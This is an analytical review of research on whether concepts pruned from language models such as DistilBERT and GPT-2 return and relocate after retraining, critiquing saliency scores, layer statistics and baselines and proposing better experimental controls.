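With batches of eight sentences, two epochs amount to about 3,750 updates to the weights, which is more training than it may sound. DistilBERT originally reached 0.937 in three epochs with no earlier training in named entity recognition, while the pruned model was still at 0.928 after eight. The comparison isn't quite fair to the pruned model, which had lost half its neurons. Still, if it had kept a useful remnant of the concept, one would expect it to relearn faster than a model learning from nothing, and the figures don't show that.

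*Lost but not erased* (2026) includes the comparison this would need. The researchers trained speech models on German for 8,400 updates, switched them abruptly to French, and later taught them German again. These models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models with no earlier training in German. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with English before the switch, so the benefit didn't come merely from having learned an earlier language. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers. The models had forgotten German through further training rather than pruning, but the result makes it plausible that traces of a lost ability can speed up its return.

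### Where the concept reappeared

The main evidence for the claim that removed concepts move is how the salient neurons were distributed across the layers. Each column below adds up to 100%, so the figures seem to be each layer's share of all the salient neurons.

| Layer | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after | DistilGPT2, before | DistilGPT2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
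| 1 | 11.4% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 14.9% | 17.7% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 16.3% | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 20.1% | 14.2% | 19.7% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.7% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 9.0% | 25.8% | 7.8% |

In both models, layer 6 had the largest share before pruning and one of the smallest after retraining, though it had also lost the most neurons. The largest share moved to layer 4 in DistilBERT and layer 5 in DistilGPT2, so "earlier" means one or two layers back in a six-layer model. Lo and colleagues state the finding more cautiously in the body of the paper than in the abstract. In the body, they describe the concept as spreading over the middle and later layers and note that saliency in DistilGPT2's earliest layers fell.

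GPT-2 doesn't fit the pattern. Before pruning, the shares rose steadily from 5.6% in layer 1 to 11.4% in layer 11, but layer 12, the last, had only 0.8%. After retraining, layer 12 had 11.2%, the largest share of any layer. Lo and colleagues describe this as a roughly even redistribution and suggest that larger models may process inputs differently. The last layer's increase is also the opposite of a move to earlier layers.

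A more direct view comes from the words that neurons respond to. Lo and colleagues list the five most salient neurons in DistilBERT after two epochs of retraining, with each neuron's top words before and after.

| Neuron | Top words in the original model | Top words after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 4606 | 106, Homer, 39, Says, 57 | Aires, Civic, Lumpur, Clara, Hampshire |
| 4983 | Wilcox, Clintons, Navarro, Peterson, Wallis | Straits, Town, Congo, Delhi, Hague |
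| 4867 | M20, Laws, Nafta, Flight, WTO | Ghana, Normandy, Thousand, Troy, Holiday |
| 4976 | Workers, BioDefense, Regenerative, Sodra, Regeneration | Buckinghamshire, Dove, Manitoba, Griffith, Middlesex |
| 5134 | Everest, Odd, Grey, Trappist, Achievement | Cricket, Northridge, Cornwall, Madero, Scotia |

This is good evidence that individual neurons changed. Neuron 4983 responded to surnames and then to places, and such a list is unlikely to arise by chance. With 768 neurons to a layer, neuron 4606 is in layer 5 and the other four are in layer 6. Lo and colleagues present the list as support for redistribution to earlier layers, but four of the five strongest location neurons were in the last layer. In random samples, they also found place names such as "Durham" in layer 3 and "Fulham" in layer 4, so the middle layers did respond to some locations. Some of the words there were ambiguous,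 such as "Quincy", which is both a city and a person's name.

### Whether neurons with related meanings took over

Lo and colleagues propose that a removed concept reappears in some neurons rather than others because those neurons are "primed", meaning that they already respond to something similar and need only a small change. In DistilBERT, the neurons with high saliency after retraining tended to have high similarity as well. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had a similarity above 0.5 whether or not they were salient, so high similarity did not distinguish the neurons that took over the concept.

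Their main example is neuron 4148 in layer 5 of DistilBERT. The table lists its top words at each stage, starting with the one that activated it most. The fifth word's activation was always at least about 90% of the first word's.

| Stage | Five top words |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian |
| 2 epochs | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus |
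| 4 epochs | Maltese, Palestinian, Nuremberg, Egyptian, Nordic |
| 6 epochs | Maltese, Nuremberg, Malaysian, Nordic, Palestinian |
| 8 epochs | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic |

Lo and colleagues interpret this as a mix of old and new concepts. The neuron came to respond to words connected with places, and by the end it also responded again to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" from its original list. They call such neurons polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several different things.

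The neuron clearly changed, but it may not have learned location names. Most of its new words are adjectives for nationalities or regions. The training data labels words like "Maltese" as miscellaneous names and only actual places as locations. The only places among the new words are "Damascus" and "Nuremberg", and neither is on the list after eight epochs. The neuron could equally well have learned nationalities, which the model also has to recognise for this task.

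The five neurons in the earlier table also fit the priming account poorly. Surnames and place names are both names, and "Everest" is a place, but "Workers" and "Regenerative" have no obvious connection with Buckinghamshire.

Lo and colleagues state this conclusion cautiously, saying only that pruned concepts "tend to relocate" to neurons that had captured similar ones. They write in their limitations section that the precise relationship between saliency and similarity is unclear. Most neurons in their plots lie above 0.5 on both measures but vary widely within that region, with standard deviations of about 0.2. They also acknowledge that they confirmed the saliency scores by inspecting individual neurons, which isn't practical for large numbers.

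The published version of the paper, which appeared in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in August 2024, makes a slightly weaker claim than the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, Lo and colleagues wrote that their results demonstrate that models can blend old and new concepts in single neurons. In the published abstract, they wrote that the results suggest this, and they specified that the retraining was for named entity recognition. Both abstracts end with the claim that the work "strongly demonstrates" how resilient and fluid concepts are after removal.

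### Person names and North America

The researchers repeated the experiment on DistilBERT with person names, and the fall and recovery were much the same. F1 dropped from 0.965 to 0.020, rose to 0.947 after two epochs of retraining and stood at 0.949 after eight. Neuron 2405 had responded to "exist", "investment", "halt", "substitution" and "dog". After two epochs, "exist" was still its top word, but "Hoover" and "Spencer" had joined the list, and they stayed on it.

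Here the last two layers remained the most salient after retraining, although the middle layers were nearly as salient. Lo and colleagues describe this as a more even spread. They also report the same link between saliency and similarity as for locations, but their averages for each layer show the opposite relationship.

| Layer | Mean saliency after retraining | Mean similarity after 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|
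| 3 | 0.759 | 0.344 |
| 4 | 0.797 | 0.209 |
| 5 | 0.797 | 0.107 |
| 6 | 0.872 | 0.043 |

The layer that ranked highest for person names had changed its meaning almost completely, and mean similarity was above 0.5 only in layers 0 and 1. These averages are hard to reconcile with the claim that most neurons relearned concepts very similar to their old ones. They can't rule out, however, that within a single layer the neurons that took on the removed concept were the ones with related meanings.

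The third run tested whether a broad concept would return after its parts were removed. The dataset has separate labels for the United States, Mexico and Canada. Lo and colleagues pruned the top half of the neurons for these three, retrained the model, and scored the neurons for North America as a whole. Most layers ended with scores between 0.45 and 0.65, with a sharp fall in layer 6 and a large rise in layer 5. They conclude that the concept recovered, though "not to a significant extent". Of all the runs, this one showed the clearest shift from the last layer to the one before it, and the weakest recovery.

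### Whether the pruned neurons stayed pruned

A concept has moved to other neurons only if the original ones stayed out of use. Setting their weights to zero doesn't guarantee this. During training, the change to an incoming weight depends on the signal that arrives through it and on how the neuron's output affects the model's error, not on the weight's current value. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero can therefore regain nonzero weights at the first update.

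A researcher can prevent this by setting the weights to zero again after every update. Another way that usually works is to zero the outgoing weights as well. The neuron then outputs nothing and affects nothing, so training has no signal to change it.

Lo and colleagues don't say that they did either. They describe multiplying the weights by a mask of zeros and ones, then retraining with the same procedure as the original training. Their figures suggest that the pruned neurons stayed inactive. In the diagrams of DistilBERT after eight epochs, black units mark the pruned neurons, and according to the caption for person names, these did not activate on any actual token. Lo and colleagues also calculated the layer shares using only the unpruned neurons.

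Other parts of the paper suggest that pruned neurons could become active again. Both abstracts describe tracking saliency and similarity "in pruned neurons" during retraining, which would make little sense if those neurons could no longer respond to anything. The algorithm, as outlined, also calculates similarity only for pruned neurons. The captions are probably more reliable, since they describe what the researchers saw in the trained models. But if some pruned neurons could recover, their recovery could account for part of the apparent movement to other neurons.

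Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, avoided the problem by cutting the neurons out of the weight matrices, so the removed neurons cannot recover. They also used much larger models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that specialise in mathematics or code. To score each MLP neuron, they took the absolute value of its activations, then divided the signed difference between prompts for the target task and other prompts by the neuron's spread. The other prompts were ordinary questions and conversation, so they are absent-concept queries.

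Siam and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring neurons from every layer and then trained the models for two epochs with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. These are the results after removing about 35% of the neurons.

| Model | Original score | After pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
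| 7B, code | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| 1.5B, code | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

The models regained between 43% and 59% of what they had lost. Recovery without the pruned neurons is therefore possible at this scale, but it was far less complete than DistilBERT's. The lighter retraining may explain some of the difference.

The study isn't a replication, because Lo and colleagues removed the neurons that responded most to the concept, while these recovery figures are for models that lost the neurons least tied to the task. In a separate test, Siam and colleagues removed roughly the top 10%, and performance collapsed completely. That supports the idea that high-scoring neurons matter, but to test relocation, researchers would have to retrain the model after such a collapse and see which neurons took over.

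### Other ways for a concept to turn up elsewhere

Searches of preprints in October 2026 found no study that repeats all of Lo and colleagues' experiment on a larger model. Several recent studies are relevant to interpreting it because they found that, under other conditions, components took over a function or changed their place in the model.

Some compensation needs no retraining. When researchers switch off one part of a model, later parts can adjust within the same run and partly preserve the behaviour. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the model already has this capacity and that the ablation only releases it. This can happen when one component opposes another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one neuron raises the right answer's score by 5, and a later neuron subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 3. With the first neuron switched off,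 the second has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The later neuron's output changes even though its weights stay the same.

The researchers tested the idea in GPT-2 and in four newer models from different families, including one with 9 billion parameters. The idea implies that, in a study of concept return, a neuron's score could change right after pruning, before any retraining. Lo and colleagues' layer tables compare the original model with the retrained one but leave out the pruned model before retraining. Scoring the neurons immediately after pruning would separate the change caused by pruning from the change that comes with relearning.

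The parts that compensate also seem to depend on what the researcher removed, not just on how much damage the removal did. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. The researchers started with a set of three heads whose backups were known. From 5,000 random sets of three, they kept the 16 that best matched the original set in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed the original set, their method ranked the backups above other heads about 94% of the time. With the matched sets, the figure was 40%, which is no better than guessing. This favours the view that particular parts take over a removed concept, and it suggests comparing concept pruning with random pruning that does equal damage.

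In larger models, many of the neurons that carry a concept after pruning may have carried it from the start. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the top 3,000 neurons for a concept in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Accuracy on prompts about the concept kept falling as they switched off more neurons, so they concluded that the knowledge was spread over a much larger group. A researcher who pruned 3,000 neurons from such a model would therefore find the concept in other neurons even if nothing had moved.

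Training can also rearrange concepts in a model that has had none removed. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracked the neurons that best identify a concept as a model first learned language. In the untrained model, these neurons were most concentrated in the first layer, where neurons can only match words. This concentration grew during the first 1,000 steps. By step 100,000, the ranking of layers by their concentration of these neurons had changed fundamentally, and it changed little afterward. This late stability slightly supports Lo and colleagues, since it suggests that concepts don't keep moving between layers indefinitely, but their models were still learning a new task.

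Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, found that new components took on a function during ordinary training. They trained the smallest GPT-2 to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the answer is "Rebecca". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and backup heads take over if those fail. After three epochs, one backup head had begun copying the name, and its contribution to the answer had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. No one had removed the original heads, which had also become stronger.

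The same study, partly inspired by Lo and colleagues' work, also tests relearning. Instead of pruning the model, Chhabra and colleagues damaged its ability to do the task by training it on misleading data, such as sentences in which a random name replaced the correct one at the end. The copying heads could no longer copy the right name, and the model did not develop a new mechanism to suppress the task. When the researchers retrained it on the correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned within a few epochs.

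## Whether a higher score shows that a concept has returned

Chhabra and colleagues measured what individual components contributed to the model's answers, so they could say that the original mechanisms had returned. A contrast score supports a weaker conclusion. Some neuron always ranks first for a concept, even in a model that has lost it, and a neuron can respond strongly to a concept without influencing what the model writes. Both problems weaken the evidence that removed concepts move to other neurons. Much of the movement between layers that Lo and colleagues reported also has a simpler explanation.

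### A rank cannot register absence

Concept saliency depends only on a neuron's place in the ranking. If pruning and retraining shrank every neuron's contrast to a tenth, or even a millionth, of its former size, the order would stay the same. Every neuron would therefore keep its old saliency, and the top 100 would still score 1.0.

Some neurons will also rank highly by chance. Even if none of DistilBERT's 5,376 neurons responds to birds, each neuron's average activation will differ slightly between 50 prompts about birds and 50 others. If the neurons vary independently and their activations follow a bell curve, the largest difference will be about three quarters of a neuron's standard deviation, and the hundredth largest just under half. The 100 neurons with the largest differences would all have a saliency of 1.0 for a concept that the model doesn't have.

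The average saliency can't change much either. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their mean over all the ranked neurons is about 0.5 for any concept in any model. This matters less for place names, because Lo and colleagues use F1 to show that the ability came back and saliency only to show where. But for North America they report only saliency, and most layers could also score between 0.45 and 0.65 for a concept the model had never learned.

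A neuron's score can even rise when the neuron itself hasn't changed. A pruned neuron outputs the same value on every token, so its contrast is zero. If the researchers leave the pruned half of the neurons in the list, those neurons rank at the bottom and every surviving neuron scores above 0.5. Lo and colleagues don't say whether they left the pruned neurons in. They list the saliency of small random samples from layers 1 to 6 of the retrained DistilBERT, and the six values average 0.71, which would be surprising if they had ranked only the survivors. The counts behind some of their other figures fit a ranking of survivors only, so they may have used both methods.

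Their check on the score doesn't settle whether a high rank means a strong response to places. The neuron with a saliency of 1.000 responded most to words such as "Burger" and "Universe". The top words for a neuron at 0.716 included "rail", "Chef", "Sometimes", "aspects" and "understanding" but no places, while those for one at 0.526 included "Dortmund". The score's missing sign may explain part of this, since a neuron whose activation drops sharply on place names can score high even though its top words would not be places.

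### What pruning does to the layer figures

Lo and colleagues' main evidence for relocation is that the last layer of DistilBERT held 22.1% of the salient neurons before pruning and 9.0% after retraining. The layers' shares add up to 100%, so one layer's share can't fall without a rise elsewhere. Pruning also changes how many neurons each layer has left. The researchers removed the 2,688 neurons that were salient before pruning, so if 22.1% of those were in layer 6, that layer lost about 594 of its 768 neurons. The roughly 174 left in layer 6 make up 6.5% of all the remaining neurons.

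The same calculation for every layer gives the share of surviving neurons below.

| Layer | Salient neurons before pruning | Surviving neurons after pruning | Salient neurons after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 16.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 18.2% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 15.1% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |

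After retraining, layer 6 had 6.5% of the surviving neurons but 9.0% of the salient ones, so its survivors were still more likely than average to be salient. Layer 5 was the most over-represented, with 9.6% of the survivors and 16.0% of the salient neurons. Only layer 4 showed a sign of a shift. Before pruning, it had slightly less than an equal share of the salient neurons, but afterwards it had about a third more than its share of the survivors. On this reading, the concept stayed in the later layers, and the last layer's share fell because few of its neurons were left.

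Lo and colleagues describe the percentages as normalised by the number of unpruned neurons in each layer, which may mean they had already divided by that number. The fall in layer 6 would then be real. But the random samples from the retrained model had their highest saliency, 0.829, in layer 6, which would be odd if that layer's unpruned neurons were among the least salient.

The figures for DistilGPT2 have a different problem. Layer 6 of the unpruned model has 25.8% of the salient neurons in the concept-pruning experiment but 7.0% in the random-pruning one. The researchers trained the unpruned models in the same way, so the two figures should be close.

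The "before" and "after" columns in the concept-pruning experiment appear to be swapped. An unpruned model should have about 2,700 neurons with a saliency above 0.5, or 27 groups of 100. A pruned model has about 2,688 neurons in total, and about half of them should be salient. In the random-pruning experiment, every "before" percentage corresponds to a whole number of neurons out of 2,700 (15.481% is 418), and every "after" percentage to a whole number out of 1,300. In the concept-pruning experiment, the "before" percentages fit 1,300 and the "after" percentages fit 2,700. If those labels were correct, the pruned model would have about 2,700 salient neurons, which is more than its total number of neurons.

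The table below puts the concept-pruning columns in what is probably the right order.

| Layer | Before random pruning | Before concept pruning | After random pruning and retraining | After concept pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.0% | 5.9% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 17.8% | 17.7% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 19.3% | 19.1% | 15.6% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 19.7% | 17.5% | 14.2% |
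| 5 | 21.0% | 20.7% | 15.3% | 14.5% |
| 6 | 7.0% | 7.8% | 28.3% | 25.8% |

The two unpruned models now match closely. A swap would also explain why two of Lo and colleagues' captions conflict. The caption to the layer figures describes a dramatic fall in layer 6, while the one to a graph of the same model lists layer 6 among the layers where saliency rose. The percentages are whole numbers, which suggests that they are plain shares, since dividing by the number of surviving neurons in each layer would have produced fractions.

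If the columns are swapped, the concept in DistilGPT2 moved towards the last layer, the opposite of the reported finding. Even then, pruning explains most of the change. Layer 6 lost only about 210 of its 768 neurons, which left it with about 21% of the remaining neurons, not far below its final 25.8%.

The same arithmetic applies to GPT-2, which seemed to be the exception. Its last layer had only 0.8% of the salient neurons before pruning, so that layer kept nearly all its neurons and made up about 15% of those that remained. After retraining, it had 11.2% of the salient neurons. So in all three models, the last layer's share of the salient neurons moved in the direction that pruning alone would produce.

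### The random-pruning baseline

Lo and colleagues ran one control for general damage. They pruned half of DistilGPT2's neurons at random, retrained the model in the same way, and averaged the results over three runs. The figures are F1 scores for all names.

| Stage | Random pruning | Concept pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.443 | 0.434 |
| After pruning | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| Retrained, 2 epochs | 0.330 | 0.454 |
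| Retrained, 4 epochs | 0.402 | 0.472 |
| Retrained, 6 epochs | 0.436 | 0.495 |
| Retrained, 8 epochs | 0.453 | 0.507 |

Random pruning cut F1 by 51%, compared with 11% for pruning the neurons that ranked highest for place names. Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons probably don't capture the concepts that the task needs. But that would explain the opposite result, since removing neurons that matter less to the task should do less harm.

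They also conclude that rapid recovery is specific to pruning concept neurons, because the randomly pruned model recovered more slowly. But the randomly pruned model had far more to recover, and it gained more in the first two epochs (0.111, compared with 0.069 for the concept-pruned model). After eight epochs it had slightly passed its original score.

Another possible explanation is that the ranking missed many of the neurons that DistilGPT2 needed, especially in the first and last layers. If the columns are in the corrected order, concept pruning removed about one neuron from layer 0 (the vectors that enter the model) and about 210 from layer 6, which feeds the final labels. Random pruning would have removed about 384 from each. The model may have trouble compensating for damage to these two layers, whatever concepts their neurons represent. To separate the effect of the concept from the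 effect of the layer, a researcher would have to remove random neurons while matching the number that concept pruning removed from each layer.

The baseline is also relevant to relocation. After random pruning and retraining, layer 6 had 28.3% of the salient neurons, up from 7.0%. Random pruning leaves every layer with about a seventh of the surviving neurons, so pruning alone can't explain this rise. Targeted removal of place names can't explain it either, because the pruning was random. The extra training may have concentrated information about names in the layer closest to the output. If so, the same thing could have happened in the concept-pruned model.

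DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.034 after concept pruning removed half of its neurons. Lo and colleagues report no random-pruning baseline for this model, so removing any half of its neurons might have lowered F1 as much.

### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

A score can be accurate and well above chance but still provide little evidence about the model's behaviour. Antverg and Belinkov distinguish the information a neuron encodes from the information the model uses. For example, a neuron encodes tense if an observer can tell the tense from its activation, while the model uses the neuron for tense if changing that activation changes the tense of the word the model produces.

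How well neurons predict a concept can differ widely from how much they affect the model's output. In the experiments described earlier, classifiers could often identify an attribute even from badly ranked neurons, but zeroing hundreds of neurons usually left the output unchanged.

Lo and colleagues score the coordinates of each layer's output, which in a transformer is likely to include information that the layer didn't compute. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a high score in layer 5 may come from information that layer 3 added and layers 4 and 5 carried forward. The score shows that the information is present at layer 5, but not where the model computes it or whether any later layer uses it.

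Research on factual knowledge and memorised text has found related problems. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the claim that particular MLP neurons store facts is an oversimplification at best. It reports interpretable patterns in the MLP weights but argues that these don't amount to knowledge. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang and colleagues, 2024) tests five methods of finding the neurons responsible for a memorised text by switching off the neurons each method picks. All five showed some promise, but even the successful ones picked neurons that were not specific to one text.

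One response is to score neurons by their effect. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) did this for hate speech and gender stereotypes in GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

1. Run examples of the concept through the model. For hate speech, these were 2,000 hateful comments from Wikipedia. Average the vectors from the last layer over all tokens and all examples to get one concept vector.
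2. Choose a list of words that represent the concept.
3. Feed the concept vector into the model in place of an ordinary word and record the probability of each listed word.
4. Switch off one MLP neuron by zeroing its outgoing weights, and record the probabilities again.
5. Add up the absolute changes in the logarithms of those probabilities:

E = Σ |log p(word, neuron off) − log p(word, neuron on)|.

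If switching a neuron off halves one word's probability and raises another's by 20%, E is 0.69 + 0.18 = 0.87. For stereotypes, Kavuri and colleagues subtract the effect on one gender's words from the effect on the other's, so a neuron that affects both equally scores zero. The method needs one pass per neuron. Repeating the test on every example would multiply the number of passes by the number of examples.

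A measure of a neuron's effect should give zero to any neuron that no later part of the model uses, because that neuron can't change the final output. NEAT only approximates such a measure. It passes the layer's output directly to the step that predicts words, skipping the layers in between, so it measures what a neuron would do if those layers weren't there. It also drops the sign, so a neuron that suppresses hateful words can score as high as one that promotes them. And the average of many final-layer vectors is an input that the model would never normally receive.

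In a small test of the hate-speech neurons, Kavuri and colleagues switched off ten neurons and checked how well the model predicted the last word of ten sentences, which apparently came from the set they had used to find the neurons. Worse predictions could result from general damage to the model as easily as from the loss of a concept.

### Neurons that serve several concepts

Even a neuron that the model uses for one concept may also serve other concepts. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They define a neuron as a coordinate of a layer's output, as Lo and colleagues do, and their concepts are the categories in labelled datasets, such as positive and negative film reviews or types of news.

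In one GPT-2 experiment, researchers ranked the neurons by activation for each category and took the top 30%. For film reviews, the positive and negative lists shared more than 60% of their neurons, compared with the 30% expected from two random lists. Part of this overlap comes from the ranking, since a neuron that is highly active on every input will be near the top for both categories. Still, a developer who removed the "positive" neurons would also remove most of the "negative" ones.

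Haider and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing neurons to mask: the activation ranking, a probe, and the probeless ranking that Lo and colleagues used. All three damaged concepts the researchers wanted to keep. The activation ranking suppressed the target concept most strongly, with side effects similar to the others', so the probeless ranking was not the best available guide to which neurons to remove.

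They argue that a neuron often handles different concepts at different levels of activation. For most neurons in the Llama model, the activations for each category roughly followed a bell curve. In the highest-ranked neurons, the curves for different categories had different centres and overlapped little, but the curves overlapped much more in lower-ranked neurons. In one neuron, science and technology stories about computer chips produced activations near the average for that category. Technology stories that were also about business, such as subscription plans, produced higher activations, and those that touched on sport or world affairs produced lower ones.

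Their method, NeuronLens, therefore assigns a concept to a range of a neuron's activations,

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on that concept, and τ sets the width. The researchers change the neuron only when its activation falls within the range. Compared with masking whole neurons, this reduced damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points overall, and by up to 14 in the Llama model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed the same or improved in most settings, although the models became slightly worse at predicting text from Wikipedia.

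These ranges create a problem for contrast scores. Suppose a neuron outputs about 2 on prompts about birds, 0 on prompts about tools and 4 on prompts about vehicles, and the negative set contains equal numbers of tool and vehicle prompts. The negative mean is 2, so the contrast score for birds is zero, even though an output near 2 perfectly distinguishes bird prompts from the others. If retraining then lowered the neuron's output on vehicles from 4 to 0, the score would rise to 2 even though the neuron's response to birds had not changed. A researcher who reported only the score might conclude that the neuron had learned about birds. Reporting the affirmative and negative means separately would show that only the negative mean had changed.

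### Controls for a retraining study

A study can answer most of these objections if the researchers plan for them before they prune the model. The first change is to report standardised scores instead of ranks. The table shows how the choice of standard affects the result for neuron A from the first worked example if its contrast shrinks tenfold while its variation within each set of prompts stays the same. It assumes that the neuron is in the top 100 and that all the others shrink in proportion.

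| Score | Original | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Concept saliency | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Raw contrast | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| Contrast divided by spread over all prompts | 1.98 | 1.09 |
| Contrast divided by spread within each set | 13 | 1.3 |

Dividing by the spread over all the prompts hides much of the loss, because that spread includes the contrast itself. With sets of equal size, the result can't exceed 2. Dividing by the spread within each set avoids this problem.

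The researchers also need to know how high a neuron can score by chance. They can estimate this by shuffling the labels on the prompts many times, recalculating every neuron's score after each shuffle, and recording the highest. If no neuron in the pruned model scores above this chance level but several do after retraining, the scores indicate that the concept was absent after pruning and returned with retraining.

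A model could represent a concept even if no single neuron scores highly for it. Suppose 100 neurons each have a standardised contrast of 0.2, which is well within the range of chance for a single neuron. If they vary independently, their standardised sum has a contrast of 0.2 × √100 = 2, which would separate the two sets of prompts quite well. Checking whether the concept is present would therefore require a test of the model's behaviour, or a probe that combines many neurons, as well as the individual scores.

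Tracking an unrelated concept alongside the removed one separates relearning from general recovery. Suppose a developer prunes the bird neurons, and the average score of the best surviving neurons falls to 0.1 for birds and 0.4 for tools. After retraining, the bird score has risen by 0.9 to 1.0 and the tool score by 0.7 to 1.1, so only 0.2 of the bird score's rise is specific to birds. The comparison works best if the two concepts are about equally common in the training data and had similar scores at the start. Lo and colleagues didn't track one concept while removing another.

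A third control, which Lo and colleagues did not use, is to leave the concept out of the retraining data. This would show whether any of the concept had survived, but removing every trace of birds from a large body of text is difficult.

Deeb and Roger offer a more practical design, developed to test whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. They give an attacker some of the removed facts and check whether the attacker can recover others that can't be guessed from them. A study of pruned concepts could retrain the model on prompts about robins and sparrows, then test it on facts about penguins that can't be inferred from the retraining data. If the model recovered the penguin facts, they must have survived in its weights in some form.

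The last control is a second ablation. After retraining, researchers switch off the neurons whose scores have risen most and test the model on birds again. If these neurons now carry the concept, performance on birds should fall further than performance on tools, and further than it does when the same number of random neurons in the same layers are switched off. Lo and colleagues didn't run this test, although it addresses their claim about relocation most directly.

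The researchers should choose the neurons with one set of prompts and test them with another, to reduce the risk of mistaking a result of how they chose the neurons for a discovery. A commenter on the LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall* pointed out that sorting even random neurons by estimated effect would turn up a small set with a large influence.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because other parts of the model can compensate. Performance might not drop even if the model normally uses these neurons. A second test would be to shift the neurons towards their usual values for another concept, as Antverg and Belinkov did.

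## Whether the score follows the concept or the words in the prompts

A neuron could pass all of these controls and still respond only to the word "bird". Its score would be well above chance and could rise by more than the score for an unrelated concept. Switching it off would make the model worse at questions about birds, because the model has to read the word to answer them. Whether such a neuron gets a high score depends on which words the two sets of prompts share.

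### Words on one side and words on both

Like the bird detector described earlier, a neuron that responds only to the word "city" scores high against absent-concept queries, but its responses cancel out against negated ones. The table compares this neuron with three other invented neurons at the last token.

| Prompt | Responds to the word "city" | Responds to any mention of a city | Responds unless there is a "not" | Responds to a statement that something is a city |
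|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is a city (affirmative) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A hammer is a tool (absent-concept) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Paris is not a city (negated) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score with absent-concept query** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Score with negated query** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The absent-concept query does not distinguish the word detector from the neuron that responds to any mention of a city. The negated query rules out the word detector, but it also rules out the neuron that responds to any mention, which is close to what most people would mean by a neuron for the concept. The same query gives a high score to a neuron unrelated to cities. Only the last neuron scores 3 in both comparisons, which is a reason to vary the concept and the negation separately in one crossed design.

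Using many different words helps, but other surface features can still differ between the sets. Lo and colleagues compared a large number of place names with all other tokens, so a neuron that detected a single name would have scored low. But place names begin with capital letters, unlike most tokens in running text. The five top words for their highest-scoring neuron, which included "Burger" and "Universe", had little to do with location, but all five were capitalised. Comparing place names only with other capitalised words would have tested whether the neuron was responding to capital letters. Similarly, Siam and colleagues compared mathematics prompts with ordinary questions and conversation, so a neuron that responds to digits could have scored high for mathematics.

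A plausible label can hide this kind of error. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines features from sparse autoencoders, including one labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". As its title indicates, such a feature can also respond to "coffins", which shares only its first four letters with "coffee". Some features did fit their labels. When the researchers increased the activation of one for regret, mourning and sadness, the model's text became more negative whatever the tone of the input. For many others, neither the activations on short texts nor the effect on the output matched the label.

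### Neurons that separate two senses of a word

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) give the best reply to this objection in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*. They use the expert method, which ranks neurons by Average Precision, and say it can distinguish two senses of one word, such as apple the fruit and Apple the company. A neuron that detected only the word couldn't do that. However, they cite a later paper by Suau's group for this claim and don't test it themselves.

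Suau and colleagues tested this directly in the original study. For 1,344 of their concepts, the positive sentences used a word in one sense and the negative sentences didn't contain the word. For the other 297, both sets contained the word but in different senses, such as "note" meaning a reminder or a musical sound.

In RoBERTa-large, almost every concept had a unit with an Average Precision above 0.90 when the negative sentences lacked the concept's word. When the positive and negative sentences both contained it, the best scores varied widely and many concepts had no unit that detected them well. Across the ten models tested, at most 17 of the 297 concepts (5.7%) had a unit that reached 0.985 in this harder comparison. When the negative sentences lacked the word, one model had units that reached a stricter threshold of 0.997 for 240 of the 1,344 concepts (17.9%).

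The location of the units also suggests that many of the high scores came from detecting words. Units that separated sentences with a word from sentences without it were most common in the early layers, especially in GPT-2. Few units in the first layers separated two senses of a word, perhaps because those layers have done little to combine the word with its context.

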